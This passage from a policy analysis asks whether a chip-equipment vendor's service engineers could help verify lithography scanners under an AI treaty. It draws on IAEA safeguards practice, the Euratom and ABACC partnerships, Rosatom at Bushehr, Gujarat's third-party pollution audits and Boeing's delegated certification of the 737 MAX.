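The inspectorate could get some evidence of the engineers' reliability from minor discrepancies. If a chipmaker moved a scanner to another building and forgot to update the declaration, the inspectorate could check whether the engineers mentioned the move. But nobody would have pressured them to keep quiet about a clerical error, so engineers who reliably report innocent mistakes might still say nothing about a diversion their host government had ordered.

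A state that plans to cheat will first try to keep the engineers from noticing or reporting it. It could have the chipmaker postpone their visits, ask the vendor to replace an engineer who asks too many questions, or bribe or threaten them. It need not do this at every site. Suppose that *r* is 0.95 at 55 sites and 0.2 at the other five. The average is 0.89, comfortably above the break-even point. But a state that knew where *r* was low would take a machine from one of those five sites, where the mean delay would be 1.2 months, more than twice the delay under monthly visits. The inspectorate should therefore care about *r* at the site a cheating state would choose, which is likely to be well below the average.

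Nuclear inspectors have sometimes lost access when it mattered most. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2009 and within a few years resumed work on uranium enrichment and plutonium production, according to Georgia Tech. In 2024 the IAEA still had no access to the Yongbyon nuclear site and could not confirm whether its facilities were operating. Iran refused normal inspections after military attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 it told the IAEA (2026) that conditions had made them "legally untenable and materially impracticable." Iran's refusal does not prove that it had planned to cheat, but it shows that even inspectors backed by a treaty can lose access in a crisis after years of having it. Service engineers would have only a commercial contract, unless the treaty also protected their access.

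In both of these cases, however, everybody knew that the inspectors had gone. It would also be obvious if engineers stopped reporting, since the inspectorate expects a weekly report on each machine. If it sent inspectors whenever a report failed to arrive, a state could gain little time by shutting the engineers out. The danger would then be a false report that all is well, which requires an engineer to lie or somebody to forge the report. Most people are probably less willing to sign a false statement than to keep quiet, so requiring engineers to report every week should produce a higher *r* than asking them to speak up if something looks wrong.

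This rule's weakness is that reports will often be missing for innocent reasons, such as an engineer falling ill, a fab closing for a holiday, or a trade dispute delaying a visa. If 2 percent of the weekly checks failed to happen and each gap led to a four-person-day visit, inspectors would spend about 1,300 extra person-days a year, two-thirds of the time they had saved. The inspectorate would have to accept some gaps without a visit, and a state could learn over time how many it accepts.

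No published experiment has measured *r* for service engineers, so any figure is a guess. A value of 0.8 or higher seems plausible for a missing EUV machine at a site with a large resident team, in a country with independent courts. If the government itself is cheating and can threaten the engineers or their families, *r* could well be below 0.5. Cutting visits may therefore be least safe in the countries that other members most want to watch.

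### Is inspector time the main expense?

The IAEA's regular verification budget for 2026 breaks down as follows.

| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| The three inspection divisions | 68.6 |
| Instruments | 25.0 |
| Safeguards information technology | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 |
| Laboratories and other analytical services | 12.6 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 |
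| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 |
| **Total** | **171.4** |

Inspection is the largest item in the IAEA's regular budget for verification, at 40 percent, but the other 60 percent goes on things that vendors' engineers would not replace. The regular budget also leaves out capital spending and activities the IAEA has not yet funded. With these included, the IAEA puts its verification needs for 2026 at €223.7 million, and the inspection divisions' €68.6 million is 31 percent of that.

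Unlike the IAEA, a scanner inspectorate would not need laboratories to analyze uranium, but it would need lithography experts, who are scarce and presumably expensive. If it still cost as much per field day as the IAEA, monthly visits to 60 sites would cost about €33 million a year in total. The €9 million saving would be a little over a quarter of this, before subtracting the cost of the engineers' reports.

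Scanners would also be only a small part of an AI treaty's verification. Inspectors would probably have to keep track of millions of AI chips and check what data centers do with them, and governments would run intelligence programs to look for secret fabs. If the whole inspectorate's budget matched the IAEA's verification budget, €9 million would be about 5 percent of it. The share would be smaller still if governments' spending on intelligence were included in the total.

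Cameras could replace some of the same visits. At the end of 2024 the IAEA had 1,359 cameras running or ready to use, and it collected 1,927 streams of safeguards data remotely from 167 facilities. Putting one camera on each EUV machine would take fewer than a quarter as many cameras, and would avoid the risk of someone threatening an engineer's family. However, chipmakers might well prefer a familiar engineer to a foreign camera in their clean rooms, and a camera cannot show whether a machine has a new part inside. The IAEA's experience also suggests that the savings would be modest. It estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, a seventh of what the scanner model predicts.

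The saving in inspectors' time might still matter more than its cash value suggests. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) listed a rising safeguards workload and continuing budget constraints among the agency's challenges. Member states had just frozen the agency's regular budget in cash terms, rejecting a 3.8 percent increase to cover higher prices. An AI inspectorate under the same pressure could not simply hire more inspectors as its work grew. It would probably keep the 38 inspectors no longer needed in the model and send them to look for undeclared machines or count chips, tasks that vendors' engineers are badly placed to do.

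## Why does the IAEA check operators' work instead of relying on it?

Nuclear plants employ people who weigh, analyze and record the material on site. The IAEA could save most of its inspectors' time by accepting their figures, but since the early 1970s it has insisted on checking them. A scanner inspectorate that used vendors' engineers would also have to decide how far to trust what they report. The IAEA's approach is a useful guide because the agency relies on operators a good deal, under certain conditions.

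### What the model agreement requires

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is a template for safeguards agreements with states that do not have nuclear weapons. Paragraph 7 requires each state to keep a system of accounting for its nuclear material. The IAEA verifies the system's findings, and must include "independent measurements and observations" in doing so. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to "make full use" of the state's system and avoid "unnecessary duplication" of the state's work.

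The IAEA may use any figure that an operator produces, but it may not base its conclusion on those figures alone. The wording does not require inspectors to remeasure everything, and paragraph 6 recommends random sampling to keep costs down.

Operators' staff do some of the physical work of an inspection. Paragraph 87 forbids inspectors to run any part of a plant or give its staff orders, so they have to ask the operator to carry out any operation they need. Under paragraph 75, inspectors can watch the operator take samples and calibrate instruments, and take away duplicate samples for their own laboratories.

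How much checking a state receives depends partly on how good its own accounting system is. Paragraph 7 requires the IAEA to take account of the system's "technical effectiveness," which is mostly a matter of measuring well and is little evidence of honesty. Paragraph 81's criteria for setting inspection effort are more relevant to honesty. They include how well the state's figures agree with the IAEA's and how far plant operators are "functionally independent" of the state's accounting system. That independence counts in a state's favor. A vendor is also separate from the operator, so its reports might earn some credit for the same reason.

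The agreement also caps routine inspection. It allows a sixth of a 300-day man-year, or 50 person-days, for each reactor in a state. (Monthly visits in the scanner model come to 48 person-days per site.) Inspectors normally have to give a week's notice, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants, although they can make some visits unannounced. The IAEA thus visits a typical reactor on a few days a year, and the operator usually knows the dates in advance. For the rest of the year it depends on records, seals and cameras.

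### How inspectors test an operator's figures

Suppose a fuel plant has 400 drums, each supposed to hold 20 kilograms of uranium. The check would go roughly as follows.

1. The operator measures the uranium in each drum, often by chemical analysis of samples, and enters the results in the plant's accounts.
2. The state sends the IAEA a report based on those accounts within 30 days of the stocktaking.
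3. Inspectors pick 25 drums at random, so the operator cannot know beforehand which figures they will test.
4. They measure those drums again, often with instruments that read the uranium's radiation from outside.
5. They subtract their figure for each drum from the operator's and test whether the differences are larger than measurement error would explain.

If the differences are small enough, the IAEA uses the operator's figures for all 400 drums, including the 375 that no inspector measured.

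Now suppose the operator has removed 80 grams from every drum and still declares 20 kilograms in each. The plant is missing 32 kilograms. Because of measurement errors, the difference between the two figures for a drum has a standard deviation of, say, 100 grams. Inspectors who test one drum at a time might investigate any difference above 300 grams, or three standard deviations. With 80 grams missing from each drum, the chance that at least one of the 25 exceeds that limit is only about 30 percent.

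The average difference is much more revealing. Random errors partly cancel out, so the average of 25 differences has a standard deviation of 100 ÷ √25 = 20 grams, and the limit falls to 60 grams. The true average is 80 grams, and the chance of an alarm rises to 84 percent. Inspectors can also scale the average up to the whole stock to get what statisticians call the *D* statistic:

*D* = 400 drums × 80 grams = 32 kilograms

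Averaging also produces fewer false alarms. If nothing has been stolen, testing 25 drums one at a time would produce at least one false alarm about 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for testing their average. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the IAEA's sampling plans assume tests on one item at a time, even though a test on the combined difference is better at detecting small falsifications spread over many items. Inspectors can run both tests on the same measurements.

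Averaging reduces only errors that vary from drum to drum. If either side's instrument is badly calibrated, every reading that day is off by the same amount, and more readings do not help. The table adds a calibration error with a standard deviation of 30 grams, which raises the limit for the average to 108 grams. It also shows a cruder theft, in which the operator empties one drum and takes 12 kilograms from another.

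| How the 32 kilograms went missing | Test | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80 grams from every drum | One drum at a time | 30% |
| 80 grams from every drum | Average of 25 drums | 84% |
| 80 grams from every drum, with calibration error | Average of 25 drums | 22% |
| All from two drums | Either | 12% |

Calibration error removes most of the advantage of averaging, which helps explain why the model agreement gives inspectors the right to check how operators calibrate their instruments. Any measurement of either drum would expose the two-drum theft, but inspectors who look at 25 of 400 drums will probably miss both. They would need a quick check on many more drums.

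If only the operator measures the drums, a theft of uranium might never show up. A plant's accounts compare the stock recorded in the books with the stock the operator measures, and the gap is called material unaccounted for. An operator who removes 32 kilograms and overstates the remaining stock by 32 kilograms will report a gap of zero. According to *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, the purpose of remeasuring is to protect against this kind of falsification.

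Both kinds of cheating have counterparts in a fab. Understating the output of every scanner by 3 percent is like removing 80 grams from each drum, and inspectors might detect it by comparing the chipmaker's declaration with independent usage data for a few dozen machines. A missing EUV machine is more like an empty drum. If inspectors checked 25 of the 314 machines in the scanner model at random, they would have an 8 percent chance of choosing the missing one. Small random samples could therefore catch engineers who were generally careless, but would rarely catch a single false report about one machine. To catch that, inspectors would have to see every machine from time to time.

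As far as anyone knows, the IAEA's method has a good record at the plants it covers. Baker found no known major failure of the agency's strongest verification system, although few states are known to have attempted serious violations under it. Earlier inspections missed undeclared facilities, but those facilities had no declared drums for inspectors to remeasure.

### Sharing work with other inspectorates

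The IAEA has gone furthest in sharing work with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants in the European Union. For years the two organizations inspected plants together, in joint teams at some and with IAEA inspectors observing Euratom's at others. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA safeguards managers, describes the waste this caused. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis and Euratom probably took at least as many, when about half the total would have been enough.

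In April 1992 the two organizations agreed on the New Partnership Approach. They adopted a rule of "one job, one person," under which an inspector from either organization could do a task for both, subject to quality control. They also began to share laboratories, equipment and training. An ordinary power reactor would get one full stocktaking a year and three shorter inspections at quarterly intervals, each of which a single inspector from either organization could do.

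The savings were large. The table gives the IAEA's inspection effort in person-days a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
| A mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel plant | 410 | 290 |
| All the Euratom states concerned | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

(Mixed-oxide fuel contains plutonium as well as uranium, so it needs closer watching.)

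The 60 percent cut is close to the two-thirds that quarterly visits would save in the scanner model, but it is weak evidence for that figure. Two large facilities closed during the period, which would have reduced the total under any arrangement, and the plant that went from 650 person-days to 330 was not fully operating. Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute the partnership's own contribution mainly to ending the observation and joint-team arrangements, and to cutting inspections back to what the IAEA's criteria required. Much of the saving therefore came from removing duplication that the two inspectorates had created, and a new scanner inspectorate would have none to remove.

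Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, also told its board that arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks" would be unacceptable. The agency had to keep access to all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions about each plant. Euratom was an unusually strong partner, a public inspectorate with more than 30 years' experience, its own laboratories and inspectors continuously present at some plants. The IAEA still would not delegate its judgment to Euratom, so it is hard to imagine an AI inspectorate delegating its own to ASML.

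As in the scanner model, freeing inspectors' time did not reduce the budget. The IAEA used that time for other work, including safeguards in the new states of the former Soviet Union.

Argentina and Brazil also run a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes as providing for joint inspections by the IAEA and ABACC. The NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, lists principles for the arrangement that are much like those of the European partnership. Under them, ABACC and the IAEA coordinate and try not to duplicate each other's work, but each draws its own conclusions, and the IAEA still makes independent measurements. The Hiroshima Report's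 *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) describes both Euratom's and ABACC's inspections as additional to the IAEA's. Published figures for what the IAEA has saved through ABACC are hard to find.

ABACC's inspectors have a better reason to report a violation than a service engineer would. A Brazilian inspector at an Argentine plant works partly for Brazil, which an Argentine bomb would directly threaten, whereas an ASML engineer works for a company that wants to sell the chipmaker more scanners.

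### Equipment that somebody else handles

Sharing equipment is harder than sharing a laboratory, because whoever handles a camera or a scale could tamper with it. Under the 1992 partnership, Euratom's inspectors could install and remove surveillance cameras that the IAEA also relied on. Thorstensen and Chitumbo explain how the IAEA authenticated the results. The camera sat in a sealed unit designed to show whether anyone had opened it. A device on the unit indicated its location, so the IAEA could tell where Euratom had installed and removed it. The two organizations then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg. In 1995, one camera system still had no tamper-indicating device.

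Inspectors who use an operator's instrument need different precautions. The IAEA model agreement lets them verify that the instrument works, watch the operator calibrate it, and arrange extra measurements against a suitable standard. They can also send duplicate samples to their own laboratory. Duplicates taken at random are probably the stronger test. An operator who can recognize the standard could rig the instrument to measure it correctly and falsify everything else, but would not know which ordinary samples the inspectors would duplicate.

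The camera arrangement would suit service engineers. An engineer on a routine visit could fit a sealed camera and collect it six months later, and the inspectorate would have to trust only the seal and the location device. This would save the inspectorate a trip, and the engineer would not have to accuse anyone. However, an engineer could still help the operator by pointing the camera at the wrong thing or revealing its blind spots. Whether a scanner's own logs can be authenticated is a separate and harder problem.

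### Russian engineers at Bushehr

The closest nuclear counterpart to a vendor's service engineer is probably a Russian engineer at Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power plant. The Russian state company Rosatom completed the plant with a Russian reactor. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Iran took full operational control in 2013, two years after the plant joined the grid. Rosatom's staff stayed on. *Сотрудники Росатома начали возвращаться на АЭС "Бушер" в Иране* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report, describes their work as keeping the first reactor running and building two more.

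These engineers know the reactor well, come from another country and work for a company that the plant's owner pays. Bushehr would have been an obvious place for the IAEA to let a supplier's staff stand in for its inspectors, but the agency planned for ordinary safeguards from the beginning. In 2007, before Russia delivered any fuel, former Russian defense minister Sergei Ivanov said that the IAEA would seal the fuel containers in Russia and monitor the fuel until it came back for reprocessing. He added that switching the cameras off "for even one minute" would be a major violation, according to the International Business Times.

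An incident in 2012 shows why the agency might want its own information. That October, Iran unloaded the fuel from its Bushehr reactor, a few months after the Russian builder had said the plant was running at full capacity. Russian experts were helping to run the plant and presumably knew at once. The Moscow Times' *Bushehr Plant Suffers New Setback* (2012) relates that the public learned of the unloading in November from a United Nations report, when the reason was still unclear. The incident suggests that a supplier with a reputation to protect is unlikely to volunteer bad news about its own reactor, though it does not show that Rosatom hid anything from the IAEA.

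Russia's supply agreement was also meant to limit what stayed in Iran by sending used fuel back to Russia. Instead, the fuel has piled up at the plant, according to The Moscow Times' *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026). By April 2026 the plant held 210 metric tons of used fuel and 72 tons of other fuel, according to figures from Rosatom's chief in The Moscow Times' *Rosatom Prepares Final Staff Evacuation From Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (2026). Extracting plutonium for weapons from this fuel would be difficult, and the fuel remains under IAEA accounting. But an inspectorate could not have relied on the supplier to remove it.

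The war of 2026 accidentally tested whether the Russians' presence affected inspections. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and by mid-April Rosatom had evacuated all but about 20 of its staff. If the IAEA had been inspecting less because Russian engineers were there, it should have wanted to inspect more once most of them had left. Its inspectors returned to Bushehr on June 1–3, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) described the visit as part of "regular quarterly" verification. The next inspection was a little over three months later, on September 12–15, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Before the evacuation, in August 2025, the IAEA had inspected the plant on two consecutive days as part of its "planned" activities there.

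The IAEA also agreed with Euratom to inspect ordinary European reactors quarterly, and those reactors have no resident Russian staff. So the supplier's staff do not seem to have reduced the IAEA's inspection effort. The evidence is weak, because there were few inspections and the war limited what the agency could ask for. When the IAEA sets inspection effort, the model agreement lets it consider how far a state's nuclear material comes from or goes to other countries, so Russia's role as fuel supplier could in principle have affected that effort. But the agreement has no similar provision for a supplier's engineers.

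Some of the staff have since returned. Rosatom had 25 specialists at Bushehr in August and hoped to have 100 by the autumn, though its chief said staffing would not return to prewar numbers until the United States and Iran reached a settlement, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). By October 11 the number had reached 135, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Rosatom Returns 135 Personnel to Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant in Iran* (2026).

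Between June 2025 and February 2026, Iran let inspectors into almost all of its undamaged nuclear facilities at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. By June 2026, the IAEA had access only to Bushehr. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that this was still the case in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting.

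Iran has other undamaged facilities, so lack of damage cannot fully explain why Bushehr stayed open to inspectors. Iran may have kept it open because the plant runs on Russian fuel and Iran does not want to give Russia an excuse to stop supplying it. If so, Russia has helped verification because it can withhold fuel, and its engineers' knowledge of the plant has mattered little. Chipmakers similarly depend on ASML for parts and service, and a treaty could make both conditional on admitting inspectors.

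### Which of these reasons apply to a vendor?

The IAEA's most obvious reason for checking operators is that an operator who diverts uranium also keeps the accounts that would reveal it. The same reason applies to a chipmaker that declares its own scanners, but much less to a vendor such as ASML. If a chipmaker moves a scanner to a secret site, ASML does not get the chips, and it keeps its own records. To hide the move completely, the chipmaker would have to corrupt or deceive ASML.

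Nuclear safeguards already compare one party's records with another's. When uranium moves between plants, the sender and the receiver each record a quantity, and the model agreement requires states to have procedures for reviewing any difference. A false entry by one side will not match the other's. A vendor's records could be used to check a chipmaker's declaration in the same way, and an inspectorate should probably give them more weight than the chipmaker's own records.

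An honest operator can have a badly calibrated scale, and an honest engineer can copy a serial number from the wrong machine or rely on a database that has been wrong for years. If people from the same company, with the same training and database, check 300 machines, their errors could also all be in the same direction, like the calibration error in the drum example. The inspectorate would have to make some observations of its own to find these errors.

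The rule against delegation would apply fully to a vendor. Inspectorates report to governments that do not trust one another, and those governments need a conclusion from a body they jointly control. A vendor answers to its shareholders and to the law of its home country, so a rival government could reject any finding that relied entirely on the vendor's engineers, even if they never made a mistake.

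Safeguards are also meant to detect cheating by states, which could give orders to both their plant operators and their national accounting offices. A state could not give orders to a foreign vendor's head office, though it might be able to give them to the vendor's engineers in the country. It could also give orders to a domestic vendor that it owned, so an inspectorate would have to verify reports from that vendor's engineers, much as the IAEA verifies an operator's accounts.

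INFCIRC/153 could therefore serve as a starting point for a treaty clause on vendors. The inspectorate would make full use of their service records, avoid repeating their work unnecessarily, and still make enough observations of its own to support its conclusions. The IAEA's experience suggests that this would reduce the number of inspections but not eliminate them. The size of the reduction would depend on whether the vendor is a disinterested third party. A vendor that expects to lose a customer by reporting a violation has a motive to keep quiet, so its records would deserve less weight than those of a disinterested party.

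## Can engineers whose employer is paid by the chipmaker report on it honestly?

ASML keeps earning money from a chipmaker for years after it delivers a scanner. In 2025, service and upgrades for machines already in customers' fabs brought in €8.2 billion, a quarter of the company's €32.7 billion in sales, according to ASML (2026). That was 26 percent more than in 2024. An engineer who reported a chipmaker to an inspectorate would be reporting a customer that helps pay the engineer's salary and may be about to order more machines.

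### What ASML could lose

ASML's largest customer accounted for 23.9 percent of its sales in 2025, or €7.8 billion, and its two largest for 38 percent. ASML warns investors that losing a major customer, or even a delay in that customer's orders, could do it material harm. It also warns that customers may service more machines themselves or hire other firms to do it. A chipmaker that resented a report could therefore hurt ASML without cancelling an order, by postponing an upgrade or cutting back its service contract.

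ASML's sales are also concentrated by country. Customers in China provided 29.1 percent of sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion. In early 2026, 45 percent of quarterly revenue came from South Korea, home of the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. A government that wanted to punish ASML for a report could pressure several chipmakers at once.

Customers' opinions also affect pay. ASML's *Remuneration report* shows that a Customer Trust Survey determines 10 percent of the top managers' target annual bonus. In 2025 the survey produced the maximum payout, which works out at about €253,000 for the chief executive, or less than 4 percent of that year's total pay. That is too little to motivate anyone to hide a treaty violation. But the company aligns its managers' performance measures with those of the wider workforce, so a support engineer's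 bonus may also depend partly on customer satisfaction.

Edison Alameda, an EUV engineer in Arizona whom ASML profiles, sees himself as an advocate for the customers who use its machines. He told ASML that keeping their trust requires balancing openness with discretion about their data, and he finds it most rewarding to get a machine running again and earn the customer's recognition. These are good qualities in a service engineer, but an inspectorate would be asking someone with these habits to send a third party information about the customer every week.

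### Auditors paid by polluters

The best evidence on how privately paid checkers behave comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state's pollution control board. Each plant used to choose its own auditor and negotiate the fee. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these terms for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left the other 240 under the old system.

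The new system had four features.

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. Under the old system plants paid about 24,000 rupees, although a full audit cost about 40,000 to carry out.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew this might happen but not when.
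- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

The colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, so the researchers could check the accuracy of both groups of reports. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the research center whose members ran the trial, states that 29 percent of reports under the old system falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. The new system lowered this by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the work rather than a change of auditors.

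Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 percent really did. Even if every violation they reported was genuine, they reported only 12 percent of the violations, so their reporting reliability, *r*, was at most 0.12. In the scanner model with quarterly inspections, an *r* of 0.12 would give a mean delay of 1.33 months before the inspectorate learned of a missing machine, compared with 1.5 months without any reports. If the new system reduced false particulate readings by the same four-fifths as false readings overall, *r* would have risen to about 0.82, above the model's break-even value of 0.72.

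Plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the board reserves its harshest penalties for them. In a separate arm of the trial, the researchers raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this is because there were still several steps between an inspection and punishment.

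Gujarat changed its rules in 2015, and software now assigns auditors to plants at random. 3ie (2019), the organization that funded the trial, reports that the state also adopted fixed fees and rechecks by academics. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the price. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that the national government has since added random assignment to its own rules.

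ASML's engineers would probably do better than Gujarat's auditors did under the old system. The auditors' low fees suggest that many of them skipped tests, whereas a service engineer has to work on the machine anyway. A plant could also switch to a more lenient auditor the following year, but the owner of an EUV machine has no other vendor to switch to. However, a government hiding a treaty violation would have more at stake than the auditors' clients, who risked fines or a temporary shutdown, and it could use its police to pressure the engineers.

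### What a lithography scheme could copy

Repeat checks would be the easiest feature to copy, and they might work better on scanners than on emissions. Emissions change from day to day, so the colleges had to measure soon after the auditor, whereas a missing scanner would still be missing weeks later. An inspector who found an empty space in March could show that every report since the machine left had been false. Quarterly visits to all sites would produce 1,256 inspector checks a year, or 8 percent of the engineers' 16,328. Gujarat's rate was 20 percent, but each inspector check would test several weeks of reports. The visits would have to be unpredictable, or a state could borrow a machine between them.

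Repeat checks would be less effective at exposing false reports about modifications, because an inspector who found a forbidden module would have trouble proving it was there when the engineer last opened the machine.

Random assignment would only partly work. There is only one EUV vendor, so an inspectorate cannot pick one at random, and moving engineers around freely would undermine their ability to notice changes, which comes partly from staying with the same machines. The inspectorate could still draw lots each week to decide which member of the resident team makes the check, and sometimes bring in an engineer from another fab. The chipmaker should have no say in the choice.

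Central payment is even harder to arrange. The inspectorate could pay for the time engineers spend on reports, about €0.5 million a year in the scanner model. But chipmakers would still pay ASML for service and upgrades. They paid €8.2 billion in 2025, which is 48 times the IAEA's annual verification budget, so no inspectorate could take over those payments. Gujarat's present system gives some reason to hope that who pays matters less than it seems, since the state lets plants pay their auditors now that the plants can no longer choose them or bargain with them. The Gujarat trial cannot show how much central payment matters, because it introduced central payment and random assignment together.

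A bonus for accuracy would do little to make engineers check. Scanners would nearly always be in order, so an engineer who just copied last week's entry would usually collect the bonus too. The inspectorate could instead reward engineers for reporting discrepancies that its own inspectors later confirmed. That would encourage them to look, but they would earn more when their customers got into trouble, and chipmakers would hate that.

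### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some employees of aircraft makers check on its behalf that a design or a finished plane meets FAA rules. Their employer continues to pay them. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Before both crashes, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

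*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, is the most useful of the official investigations for a treaty designer. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA still had a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general does not attribute the failure to a few dishonest employees.

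An inspectorate could easily end up in the same position. It would use ASML's engineers partly because they understand scanners better than its own staff do, so it might not notice when their reports left out something important. It would need at least a few lithography experts of its own to judge the reports.

Commercial pressure was also a concern. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) found that Boeing, the FAA and the inspector general all identified problems during the years of the MAX's certification that might have affected the certification, though none was specific to that plane. By 2021 the FAA had taken steps to deal with undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for it, but the inspector general was still not convinced that the agency's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had also inappropriately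 influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of the work to return the MAX to service after two crashes and a worldwide grounding.

Boeing's employees were judging their own employer's product, whereas ASML's engineers would mostly be judging what a customer had done with a machine. They would be in the same position as Boeing's employees only if ASML itself broke the treaty, for example by selling a forbidden upgrade. An inspectorate should not rely on ASML's engineers to report that.

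Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which the leaders of the House Transportation Committee (2021) pressed the FAA to implement without delay. Under the law, the FAA approves the people a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the manufacturer's supervisors are forbidden to interfere with their work. A treaty could borrow both provisions without requiring the inspectorate to employ the engineers.

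The FAA has since returned some other powers to Boeing. It had taken over the final safety check on each new 737 MAX in 2019, and on each new 787 in 2022 because of production problems. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did these checks in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA decided that Boeing could do them all again because the two had been reaching similar findings, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). Government inspectors will still oversee the factories and plan to spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The decision does not cover the approval of new designs, which is where the FAA missed the flaw in the MAX.

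Having engineers and inspectors take turns checking scanners would suit an inspectorate. Suppose engineers find one discrepancy in every thousand checks, such as a serial number that does not match the declaration, while inspectors find ten. In a year of quarterly visits, the inspectors would find about 13 discrepancies, compared with the one predicted by the engineers' rate. The inspectorate would then know that the engineers were missing or hiding most of them. Similar rates would be evidence that the engineers were not careless, but would not show whether they would stay silent under pressure.

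### Could the vendor afford to annoy a customer?

ASML could probably let its engineers report honestly on chipmakers that use its EUV machines. A chipmaker that stopped buying from ASML would have no other supplier and would soon fall behind its rivals. ASML also ended 2025 with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, more than a year's sales, so other customers would probably take any machine that a chipmaker refused in retaliation. The largest customer could still hurt ASML by delaying orders, but it would also hurt itself.

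ASML's position is weaker in immersion DUV, where Nikon and now Chinese companies make rival machines. ASML expects competition from companies driven by their countries' desire to be self-sufficient, and reports from its engineers would give those countries another reason to buy domestic machines. The argument fails for older DUV machines, because Nikon and Canon compete with ASML on price and many owners don't need a vendor. China cannot buy EUV machines, so ASML's €9.5 billion of sales there come from the products whose customers can most easily do without ASML.

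A treaty could reduce the problem by requiring the same reports from every vendor. A chipmaker could not then avoid the reports by switching from ASML to Nikon, and ASML could tell an angry customer that it had no choice. This would work for machines from any country that joined the treaty and enforced the rule. It would do less to protect ASML's sales in a country that wanted to replace foreign machines anyway.

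Penalties could also make concealment a bad bargain. Suppose that reporting a violation would cost a vendor *L* in lost profit, that concealment has a probability *q* of coming to light, and that the fine would be *F*. A vendor that cared only about money would report if:

*qF* > *L*

For the sale of one EUV machine at an assumed €250 million, *L* is €132 million at ASML's overall gross margin of 52.8 percent. If *q* is 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed €1.3 billion, or 4 percent of ASML's 2025 sales, which is severe but conceivable. If the vendor feared losing its largest customer for a year, *L* would be €4.1 billion and the fine would have to exceed €41 billion, more than ASML sells in a year.

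The value of *q* depends on the violation. In the scanner model, inspectors always notice a missing EUV machine at their next visit, so *q* is close to 1 and ASML would gain almost nothing by concealing the loss. A fine somewhat larger than the profit on the lost sales would be enough to deter concealment. A modified immersion machine, however, could escape inspectors for years. Penalties therefore work much better for missing EUV machines, where the inspectorate least needs the engineers' reports, than for modifications, where it might have no other evidence.

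Fines would work worst against retaliation by a whole country. If ASML expected to lose a year of sales in China, *L* would be about €5 billion, and at a *q* of 10 percent no plausible fine would be large enough. The Netherlands could make a stronger threat, because ASML needs its license to export EUV and immersion machines. For an old DUV machine, the vendor might lose only a small service contract, and a modest fine would outweigh that loss. But the vendor's engineers may not have seen the machine for years.

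Any penalty for concealing violations also gives a vendor a reason to avoid learning about them. ASML could avoid liability by telling its engineers to look only at the part they came to fix. Requiring a signed weekly report on each machine would make this harder, because the vendor could not later claim that nobody had looked.

### The engineer's own risks

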